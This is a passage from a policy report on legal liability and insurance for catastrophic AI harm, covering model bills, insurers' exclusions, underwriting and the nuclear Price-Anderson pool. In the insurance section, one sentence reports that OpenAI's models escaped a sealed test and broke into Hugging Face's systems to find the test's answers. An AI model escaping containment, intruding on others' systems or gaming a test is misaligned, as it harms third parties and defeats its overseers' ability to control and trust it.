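|---|---|---|
| Court awards, 2001 | $3.8 million | $961,000 |
| September 11 Victim Compensation Fund | $2.0 million | $1.7 million |
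| Agency VSLs, after 2000 | $5.4 million | $5.9 million |

The awards vary widely. In cases the two scholars collected, the family of a 77-year-old killed in a collision with a train received $10,000, and another family received $18.2 million after a car accident. Plaintiffs may also collect less than the jury awards. One study they cite found that winners of million-dollar verdicts collected about 57% of the amount awarded.

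Courts usually award less than the value of a statistical life because wrongful-death law compensates the survivors. They can recover the income the victim would have provided and, in most states, something for their distress, but normally nothing for the victim's own loss of future life. The formal rules can therefore leave almost no damages for a retired person without dependents who dies painlessly, although juries often award more. Posner and Sunstein found only five states that counted the loss of life itself: Arkansas, Connecticut, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico.

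That omission makes some sense if the purpose is compensation, since nobody can compensate the dead. But Pressman, a legal scholar, argues that it leaves too little deterrence against activities that kill people. A company that causes a mass disaster pays many awards, so the mean award matters more than the median. The mean in 2001 was about 60% of the $6.1 million that the EPA used that year. If the whole $1 trillion in Weil's larger risk consisted of deaths, and juries discounted them by the same proportion, the extra damages in the example would fall from $10 billion to about $6 billion.

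Posner and Sunstein propose that courts count the victim's lost life as well as the family's losses, which they expect would at least double the average award. Under their proposal, agencies would add losses to dependents and stop using one number for everybody, and both courts and agencies would reconsider how they value children and foreigners. Weil agrees that tort law should count the value of a person's life to that person. But valuing each life individually would be slow after a disaster with thousands of victims. The September 11 fund used a compromise, calculating each victim's lost earnings but setting other losses at $250,000 per victim plus $100,000 for each surviving spouse and child. It paid 2,878 families in less than three years.

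### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a bill for state legislatures to copy. The bill adopts strict liability but not Weil's extra damages.

The law defines harm as catastrophic if it kills 100 people, seriously injures 500, does more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The deaths can come from a single event or from all of a developer's models over 12 months. Counting deaths over 12 months could make the law much broader than its title suggests. If 500 million people use a developer's models, 100 unrelated deaths a year is one for every five million users. A frontier developer is one that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and controls a model capable of catastrophic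 harm.

The next section bars a developer from arguing that its model acted on its own or in an unexpected way. The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and makes developers strictly liable for the catastrophic harm their models cause, even when criminals misuse them. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and that company can recover a share from the others. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify it, is liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by the model or its derivatives.

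The bill exempts businesses that use, resell or host a model, as well as end users and universities, unless they are part of the developer's corporate group. The exemption covers only liability under the bill, so victims can still sue a hospital or bank for negligence.

Victims have six years after discovering an injury to sue, and developers cannot use contracts to force them into arbitration or to make customers pay the developer's damages. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap when the harm involves critical infrastructure. What counts as a violation is unclear, because the strict liability section does not prohibit anything. The open-weight clause also applies to "high-capability" models, a term the bill never defines. The final sections preserve other legal claims and suggest that the law take effect 90 days after enactment.

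The Institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that strict liability gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. That incentive is weak for the largest disasters, because the bill requires neither insurance nor minimum assets. In the earlier example, the developer would still risk only $50 billion in the $1 trillion disaster. The bill would not cover the $100 million accident unless it killed or injured enough people or disrupted infrastructure. The bill would matter most for harms between about $1 billion and the most a developer can pay, where victims could recover damages without proving carelessness.

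A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), covers smaller harms. It classifies frontier models as products, so victims could sue over a defect, and it lists what courts should examine, including testing, security and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years. If a developer could not produce these records, a court could infer that they would have hurt its case. Unlike the catastrophe bill, this one also makes distributors and businesses that deploy the model potentially liable.

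### State and federal bills

Rhode Island's legislators have considered a narrower kind of strict liability. A Senate committee recommended holding a 2025 bill for further study, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracker. In February 2026, Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced a broader version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), and the House sent it to its Judiciary Committee. In April, TechNet asked the committee to hold the bill.

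The 2026 bill makes a developer liable, however careful it was, if its AI system does something that would be negligent, tortious or criminal if a human did it. The developer is not liable if it shows that the system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, or if the user or a company that modified the system intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. The bill could therefore cover a model that escapes its developer's control, but not one that helps a terrorist make a weapon.

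Other bills would reduce developers' liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes Illinois SB 3444, which would protect a developer from suits over critical harms if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. The bill's thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage are close to those in the Institute's bill, but its effect is the opposite. A developer that was careless but not reckless could owe nothing for 10,000 deaths. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315.

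California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from liability if they met standards set by a state-accredited private organization. Weil reports that it failed in 2026. Connecticut enacted a milder pilot program that spring, in which certification helps a company in court but does not fully protect it. Weil and Arnold oppose full shields because a protected developer has little reason to take precautions that the certificate does not require.

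Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, it would let individuals and attorneys general sue in federal court over defective AI products within four years, even for harm that occurred before enactment. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed the bill as introduced. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated that June, included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent.

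### The European Union

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have kept the negligence standard but made negligence easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

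The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, remains in force, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. If a case is too technical for a victim to prove a defect, a court can presume one when the victim shows it is likely. A manufacturer also stays liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm, which could matter if criminals exploit a model's weak safeguards.

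The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It ended member states' option to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries, which the old directive had allowed at €70 million or more. It does not require insurance or provide for punitive damages, so victims of a bankrupt developer would be no better off than in the United States.

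### The case against strict liability

Strict liability gives a company that can pay its damages an incentive to invest in safety, because fewer accidents mean lower costs. TechNet argues that strict liability removes this incentive, because a careful developer pays as much as a careless one. This can be right for a judgment-proof company, which cannot pay its damages in full.

Lost benefits are a more serious concern. Suppose a new model would be worth $50 billion to society, of which the developer would keep $5 billion, and its expected harm is $8 billion. Society would gain $42 billion from the release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $3 billion and cancel it. Weil answers that governments should subsidize the benefits directly rather than let developers impose risks on other people. A $3 billion subsidy would solve the problem in principle, but a legislature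 might pass the liability law without the subsidy, and estimating a new model's benefits is not much easier than estimating its risks.

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that requiring companies to carry liability insurance could cost customers more than the added safety is worth. Many accident victims already have health insurance, so if the company that hurt them must also insure against the same injuries, customers pay for both through higher prices. His argument is strongest for everyday injuries to a product's own customers and weaker for a catastrophe, in which many victims may never have bought the product and health insurance would cover little of the loss.

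Strict liability for developers could also make users less careful. A hospital that expects the developer to pay for any harm has less reason to check a model's advice. The Institute's catastrophe bill limits this effect by still allowing negligence suits against users, and Rhode Island's bill limits it by not holding the developer liable when the user was at fault.

Open release is the hardest case. TechNet warns that developers would stop sharing models if they were liable for modifications they did not know about and could not control. The Institute's five-year rule would probably stop developers from sharing the most capable models, because they earn little directly from weights they give away and cannot monitor their use or recall them. But developers also have reason to be more careful before releasing a dangerous model if they cannot recall it. Weil suggests that governments may need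 to regulate open releases directly, since no lawsuit could make a developer pay for having helped its rivals catch up.

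## Insurance that AI developers can buy now, and proposals to require it

Strict liability deters a company only if the company can pay, and companies usually rely on insurance to pay large judgments. Frontier developers can buy some liability insurance, but much less than a serious disaster would cost. Many insurers are also preparing to exclude AI risks from their standard policies.

### What insurers exclude

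Few ordinary business policies mention AI. If a chatbot's advice injures a customer, an insurer may have to pay under a general liability policy written before chatbots were common, even though it never charged for the risk. Insurers call this silent coverage. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, silent coverage made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) as of March 2026.

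Insurers are now closing the gap, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurer W.R. Berkley had asked regulators to let it refuse claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, released three AI exclusion forms, including one for generative AI in general liability policies. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, most using those forms. By April state commissioners had approved over 80% of the requests. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG, for one, has no current plans to use its exclusion.

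EconoFact, an economics website, notes that it can be hard to prove whether AI played a part in a cyberattack, which makes some exclusions difficult to apply. Berkley's exclusion avoids that difficulty by including the word "alleged", which lets the insurer refuse a claim as soon as a plaintiff mentions AI. A business could then lose its cover over a false accusation.

The Geneva Association, an insurance research group, has charted 14 AI risks against eight kinds of corporate insurance policy. Of the 112 combinations, insurers cover 13, partly cover nine and exclude 90. CSIS treats the chart as showing what businesses cannot insure, but the number of exclusions exaggerates the gap because a company needs only one policy to cover each risk. If exactly one of the eight policies covered each risk, the chart would still show 98 exclusions.

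The next exclusions will probably concern agents. Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, confirmed on July 10, 2026 that it was drafting them. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. The models took no customer data. Security officers who reviewed the incident warned that coverage under many cyber policies depends on the definition of "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, the policy may not pay for what a rogue agent does.

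### What developers and their customers can buy

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Since 2018 Munich Re has offered a policy that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers errors, poor performance and regulatory violations up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Testudo began selling cover in January 2026 for lawsuits against businesses that use generative AI. AXA XL has extended its cyber policy to cover companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

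These limits may be enough for a business with a faulty chatbot, but they would cover little of the harm from a disaster. At $12 million per death, $50 million would cover about four deaths.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. Another person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Based on the value of a statistical life, even $300 million corresponds to only 25 deaths, half the number at which the state laws begin to treat an incident as catastrophic. It is also 1.5% of $20 billion, which Trout gives as the maximum that commercial insurers could offer one company. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said insurers do not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models, because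 one mistake could cause thousands of losses at once.

The amount of cover Anthropic has is less clear. On October 26, 2026, the company published an S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic warns in the filing that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

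Companies list dangers in these filings partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The statement about insurers is more informative because it agrees with what Aon had said a year earlier. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already had one loss that its insurance did not fully cover, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that it has given some indemnities (promises to pay others' losses) without any cap.

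Both developers have reportedly considered forming a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive sets money aside for claims and can buy reinsurance from outside companies. Without reinsurance, the developer still bears the whole loss.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, although OpenAI separately protects customers against some copyright and patent claims. If the model's errors led to $50 million of malpractice judgments against a hospital that pays OpenAI $2 million a year, the hospital could recover at most $2 million from OpenAI. The cap binds only customers who agreed to it, so a bystander could still sue for the full harm.

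Frontier AI developers continue to release models while facing claims far larger than their insurance cover, so a lack of cover does not stop them. CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited, which is plausible for a small supplier whose customers demand proof of insurance.

### How an underwriter would price AI risk

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, describes how insurers might price all this. Many of its 37 authors have an interest in the market. Fourteen work for companies that sell or arrange insurance, including three at Aon, four at QBE and four at AIUC, among them Trout, the corresponding author. Among the other authors, Matthew Botvinick works at Anthropic and Adrien Ecoffet at OpenAI. According to the paper, the authors and their employers do not necessarily endorse all of it.

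Insurers normally start from past claims. According to the paper, this probably won't work for AI agents, because the length of the tasks they can complete doubles about every four months, so last year's claims came from a much less capable product. The paper recommends testing the agent and using the results in place of part of the missing claims record.

Suppose an agent answers 10 million customer questions a year. In 100,000 realistic tests it makes 20 serious errors, which implies 2,000 serious errors a year. If 1% of those lead to a claim and the average claim costs $10,000, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. A safeguard that halved the error rate would save the insurer about $100,000 a year, and the insurer could pass some of that on as a lower premium. The underwriter would also adjust for the industry, since an error in medical advice costs more than an error about opening hours,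 and would track how much the customer uses the agent during the year.

Safeguards seem to vary enough to justify different premiums. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar age and ability, the results differed widely, apparently because the developers had protected the models differently.

Testing can measure the error rate, but the 1% and the $10,000 must come from real incidents. The paper therefore proposes that insurers pool their records of incidents and near misses, including causes and costs, in a common format. The average cost is particularly hard to estimate because the amounts at stake vary so widely. A chatbot's false statement about refunds cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over false statements in its AI search summaries.

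AIUC's analysis of public data shows why an insurer should track the cost of AI incidents as well as their frequency. From 2023 to 2025, its index of incidents roughly doubled each year while its index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. AIUC warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. It also finds that the worst incidents are getting more expensive. If the average cost per incident rose fivefold over the same period, the expected loss per use would not have fallen.

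#### Many claims from one model

The underwriter then has to add a charge for the chance that many customers claim at once. Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of the large models that agents run on, so a flaw in one of those models could affect thousands of policyholders.

Suppose an insurer sells a $5 million policy to each of 1,000 businesses that all use the same model. Each year, each business has a 0.9% chance of a total loss from a failure of its own, and there is a 0.1% chance that a flaw in the model causes a total loss at all 1,000. The table shows the insurer's yearly costs if it pays 5% a year for capital.

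| | Separate failures only | With the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $45 million | $50 million |
| Capital needed | about $75 million | almost $5 billion |
| Yearly charge for capital | about $4 million | about $250 million |
| Price per policy, before expenses | about $49,000 | about $300,000 |

The shared flaw raises the expected loss across all the policies by only a tenth, but it makes each policy about six times as expensive. A reinsurer could charge less by using the same capital to back hurricane and earthquake policies too. Still, the example shows why *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the model's provider. The exclusion keeps policies affordable, but they then pay nothing in the year when all the businesses have losses. It is also hard to enforce without detailed logs, because the insurer has to show that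 an error came from the model and not from the customer's own software.

#### Pricing the developer itself

An insurer of frontier AI developers has only a handful of possible customers and cares most about disasters that have never happened. An underwriter could examine how well a model performs on dangerous tasks, how often testers get past its safeguards and how well the developer protects it from theft. These measurements can show that one developer is more careful than another, but not how likely a catastrophe is in a given year.

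Even a large number of tests cannot rule out rare failures. If 100,000 tests produce no dangerous failure, the true rate could still plausibly be 3 in 100,000. At 10 million uses a year, that would be 300 dangerous failures. These tests also cannot predict whether a terrorist will try to misuse the model.

Insurers may not get to see the most capable models. According to CSIS, the broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and outdated public tests leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". An insurer could make access to the models a condition of cover, but a developer can refuse if it expects to raise money by selling shares or to settle lawsuits from its own funds.

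*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that businesses will be able to buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers cooperate. It predicts that private insurers will offer almost no cover for catastrophes that cost more than about $50 billion.

### Whether insurance makes policyholders safer

Insured developers have less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard, so insurance will make accidents more common unless the insurer works to prevent them. Trout calls it a net regulatory effect when the insurer's prevention outweighs the moral hazard. Suppose an uninsured developer causes $100 million of expected harm a year, and buying insurance makes it careless enough to raise this to $120 million. Insurance makes the public safer if the insurer's inspections and conditions prevent $50 million of that harm, leaving $70 million, but less safe if they prevent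 only $10 million, leaving $110 million, although victims are then still more likely to be compensated than they would be without insurance.

In Trout's framework, insurers can improve safety only if something already makes companies careless, such as an inability to pay damages, a race for customers, an expected government bailout or overconfident managers. Trout sees the most room for improvement in catastrophes that hurt bystanders, and little in small accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, because the seller already risks losing those customers.

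Frontier AI is a good candidate by that standard. Trout argues that developers are racing for market share, and that each pays for its own safety research while its rivals share the benefit. One company's disaster could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, which gives each company too little reason to prevent it. AIUC would profit from more insurance, but it did not fund Trout's article.

#### Where insurance reduced harm

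The best example in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is anesthesia. Malpractice premiums rose sharply in the 1970s, so insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists collected confidential claims, studied what had gone wrong and published safer practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other medical advances probably account for part of that drop, but the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage also fell, from 56% to 32%.

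US car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes ratings. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999. The paper attributes much of the improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted. Here the insurers mostly influenced manufacturers, who wanted good ratings, rather than the drivers who held the policies.

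Factory work is an older example. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after states had clarified employers' liability and required employers to insure their workers. Insurers sent safety engineers into the factories, but machinery was also improving, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to insurance.

#### Where it did not

Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the skeptics' case in a 2022 article on the limits of regulation by insurance. Trout summarizes the skeptics' evidence that insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, and encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information that might help a plaintiff. Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree about how often.

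Cyber insurance is the skeptics' strongest example and the closest one to AI. CSIS describes a 2025 study in which Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. They set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals attacking their customers. If so, insurance also made uninsured companies less safe.

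*Underwriting the Agent Economy* largely agrees about the cyber insurance market's failures. Insurers kept their data to themselves and agreed too late on basic protections such as a second proof of identity at login. The paper suggests that earlier agreement might have limited the surge in ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. Businesses with cyber insurance recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach.

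CSIS replies that cyber insurers failed because they lacked shared data, common standards and a way to inspect their customers' systems, and that governments could provide all three for AI. That is a reasonable lesson, but so far the AI insurance market looks more like the one for cyber than the one for anesthesia. Several young companies compete to sell small policies, and they have no shared record of claims. AIUC, though, requires its customers to pass an independent evaluation each quarter, which is more than most cyber insurers required.

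*Underwriting the Agent Economy* concedes that insurers also have little influence over criminals. An insurer can reward a developer for blocking dangerous requests but cannot inspect the terrorists who make them.

The size of the policy also limits how much an insurer would spend on preventing a disaster. Suppose a developer has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. An insurer that has sold it a $300 million policy expects to pay $30,000 a year for that disaster, and would lose money by spending much more than that on prevention. Inspections aimed at smaller accidents might also reduce the larger risk, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expresses this hope even for human extinction, which nobody can insure. But a developer could reduce everyday errors without becoming any less likely to cause a catastrophe.

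### Proposals to require insurance or verification

AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require liability insurance for AI companies, as they do for nuclear plants. Trout agrees but warns that a broad, permissive requirement could do more harm than good. If it covered every kind of AI accident, insurers would focus on frequent small claims, even though customers' complaints already push developers to prevent those accidents. If many insurers competed, they might cut prices and ask few questions, as cyber insurers did.

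Trout would instead require coverage for catastrophes only, from a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. He would bar pure captives, which insure only their parent company. With a captive, a developer could comply by moving its own money into a subsidiary, and no outsider would have a reason to check the developer's safety. A captive would still keep some money available for victims if the law stopped the parent from taking it back, so a legislature that cared mainly about compensation might allow one.

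With no competitor, a single insurer could overcharge or refuse to cover a new developer that threatened its existing customers. If the insurer is a mutual, overcharging is less of a problem because the profits go back to the members, but excluding newcomers is a bigger one.

#### Insurers or licensed verifiers

Gabriel Weil gave a different argument for compulsory insurance in July 2026. Several proposals would let a developer choose and pay a private organization to verify its safety. Weil compares these organizations to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which depended on fees from the companies whose bonds they rated, so companies could shop for a favorable rating. He prefers an insurer because it loses its own money if it trusts a dangerous developer.

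CSIS defends licensed verifiers by pointing out that the state would license them, that two state laws or bills would ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check, and that insurers could use their findings. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea, sponsored the CSIS paper, and a Fathom employee co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

The license and the ban on shares would stop some obvious abuses, but they would not resolve Weil's main concern, which is that a verifier has a reason to please the developer that pays it every year. Insurers face similar pressure when they compete for customers, and the cyber insurance market shows that having money at stake does not always make them strict. An insurer has a better incentive than a verifier only if its policy is large enough that it would lose a lot of money from a mistake.

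Legislators have moved faster on verification than on insurance. Connecticut's voluntary pilot program will let the state license up to five verifiers from July 2027. A draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year and repeat the audit every six months. Illinois requires audits and bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer, while New York's amended law has no audit requirement. CSIS, however, contrasts the Connecticut and federal plans with audit requirements in both states, which it says set no standards for auditors' independence.

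#### CSIS's four recommendations

CSIS mainly wants to make AI insurance easier to sell, rather than to make developers buy it. It recommends that governments:

- build a national database of AI incidents, with anonymous voluntary reports and compulsory reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure
- bring state insurance commissioners together to limit overly broad exclusions, map the gaps in cover and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each policy covers AI
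- prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers, but hold it in reserve
- license independent verifiers and speed up work on the standards they would use

The database is the most useful of these for pricing. CSIS would model it on a US aviation program that removes names from reports and gives people who file them some protection from penalties, which is why pilots report tens of thousands of near misses and other problems a year. The database would help insurers estimate how often an agent deletes a customer's files, but it would help much less with catastrophes, because there may never be enough cases.

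The deadline would probably lead to more exclusions at first. When Lloyd's of London began requiring its insurers in 2020 to state whether each policy covered cyber losses, some chose to exclude them. But a business that knows it has no cover can look for some. If its policy is silent, it may learn only in court whether it is covered. Meta found out that way in February 2026, when a Delaware court ruled that over 20 insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of lawsuits about social media addiction.

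Abraham and the law professor Catherine Sharkey think fears about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unfounded. They argue that existing policies pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will grow, as one did for cyber risks. They may well be right about everyday losses. Abraham's earlier skepticism is compatible with this view, because insurers can build a profitable market without making their customers safer.

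### Why a mandate depends on liability

If a court would not hold a developer responsible for an accident, the developer's liability insurer expects to pay little and has no reason to reward precautions, even if the law requires a billion-dollar policy.

In the earlier example, a precaution costing $3 million a year would halve a 1% yearly chance of $1 billion of harm. The table shows how much the precaution would lower the insurer's expected payments if the developer had to carry $1 billion of cover, depending on how likely the victims are to win.

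| Chance that victims win | Insurer's expected payment | Saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | $5 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| 10% | $1 million | $0.5 million |

A lower premium can pay for the precaution if victims always win, but the developer saves money by skipping it if they win half the time or less. Strict liability makes victims more likely to win, though they still have to prove causation. Trout likewise finds that insurance works best as regulation when liability does not depend on fault, or when the law directs all claims to one party.

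Some verification bills would give insurers less reason to inspect AI developers. Ohio's House Bill 628, which CSIS considers the best model for a mature law, would presume that a verified company is not liable for harms of the kind the verifier checked. To overcome the presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, of lies to the verifier or of a serious risk that the company discovered later and concealed. A careless company would usually avoid liability, so its insurer would expect few claims and have little reason to inspect it. A state that wanted insurers to police developers should not also adopt a presumption this strong.

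The required amount of cover must also be one that developers can obtain. If a law required $1 billion and banned captives, but insurers would sell a developer only $300 million, the developer could not legally operate. Lowering the requirement to $300 million would leave most of the harm from a large disaster uninsured. Trout's proposed mutual is meant to avoid this choice by having developers jointly supply the missing capital.

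## The nuclear accident pool and proposals to copy it for AI

American nuclear plant owners already share the cost of accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, in roughly the way Trout wants AI developers to share theirs. Congress passed the Act in 1957, when utilities were largely refusing to build reactors without affordable insurance. According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), Congress wanted money to be available to the public after an accident and wanted to stop the fear of enormous claims from keeping private companies out of the industry. The Act now runs to the end of 2065.

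### How the Price-Anderson Act works

An insurer pays first after a nuclear accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which gives amounts as of July 2025, the owner of each plant site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of US insurers and reinsurers. The premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, or 0.22% of the policy limit. According to ANI's *Insurance* page, that limit applies to the site's whole lifetime, not to each accident.

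If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the country's large reactors pay the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. They owe these payments, called retrospective premiums, only after an accident. The pool has 95 reactors, including one at San Onofre in California that no longer operates, so this second layer can provide up to about $15 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes it as a self-insurance system in which every reactor owes an equal share, so the owner of a well-run reactor pays as much as the owner of a badly run one.

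When a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, owners owe a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. The industry's liability is capped at the two layers plus this surcharge. Congress has promised to consider further relief for victims, but not to provide any particular amount.

The Act also channels claims to the plant's operator. If a supplier's faulty valve causes the accident, the operator's insurance still pays, so victims don't have to work out which contractor was to blame. Insurers can also put all their capacity into one policy instead of dividing it among the operator and its suppliers. This insurance covers injury, illness, death, property damage and evacuees' living expenses. Ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

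In many European countries, taxpayers fund the compensation above private insurance that other reactor owners would fund in the United States. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the layers under the Paris Convention as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member governments together.

### A $5 billion accident and a $100 billion accident

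Suppose an accident at one plant does $5 billion of damage to the public. ANI pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the remaining $4.5 billion, paying about $47 million per reactor. The damaged reactor's owner pays the same $47 million for that reactor, less than 1% of the total damage, though it also loses the reactor. A company with ten reactors elsewhere pays $474 million for an accident it had nothing to do with.

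In a $100 billion accident, every reactor owes the maximum of $158 million plus the surcharge.

| Who pays | $5 billion accident | $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The site's insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| All reactor owners | $4.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | Nothing | $83.7 billion |

Victims of the larger accident can count on only 16 cents for each dollar of harm. At $12 million each, about 1,360 deaths would use up the $16.3 billion that the industry supplies. After either accident, a federal court would have to approve a plan for who gets paid first, because the law requires one once payments pass 15% of the available funds.

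### The record since Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 is the only serious test of the system. Insurance adjusters were ready by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave. They advanced money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half the private insurance available at the time of the accident, so reactor owners never had to pay a retrospective premium. The accident showed that the first layer can pay small claims quickly, but no accident has tested the second layer.

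The NRC worried more about the owner's own losses, so it began requiring owners to carry insurance for cleaning up a damaged site. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, sells this cover to plant owners. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, NEIL's members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. A utility that left INPO would therefore risk losing the insurance that the NRC requires.

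In one case, which Trout takes from Joseph Rees's 1996 history of INPO, a utility's managers ignored the institute's warnings. INPO then shared the warnings with the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Aashish Reddy argues in a newsletter that INPO emerged partly because reactor owners realized another company's negligence could cost them money. The timing suggests this was a minor cause. Congress added retrospective premiums, capped at $5 million per reactor, in 1975, but the industry founded INPO only after the 1979 accident. By then owners also had reason to fear tougher regulation and a public backlash against every plant. Trout credits both fears, along with peer pressure. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, so it is hard to say how much safer the insurers or INPO made the plants.

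ANI also sends engineers to inspect plants and adds a surcharge to the premium when they find problems. Trout reports that these surcharges tend to agree with the NRC's findings and with INPO's usually private safety index. So ANI can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, which cyber insurers mostly failed to do with their customers. But the inspections probably matter more than the price, because a 20% surcharge on a $1.1 million premium is $220,000 a year, a trivial sum for a plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity.

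Trout also credits nuclear insurers with estimating the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study worked out from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of operating one reactor. The government's best-known estimate was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. This is encouraging for anyone who wants insurers to price AI risk, but the 1981 study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, so the premiums it used may have reflected that accident.

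### How large a subsidy the cap is

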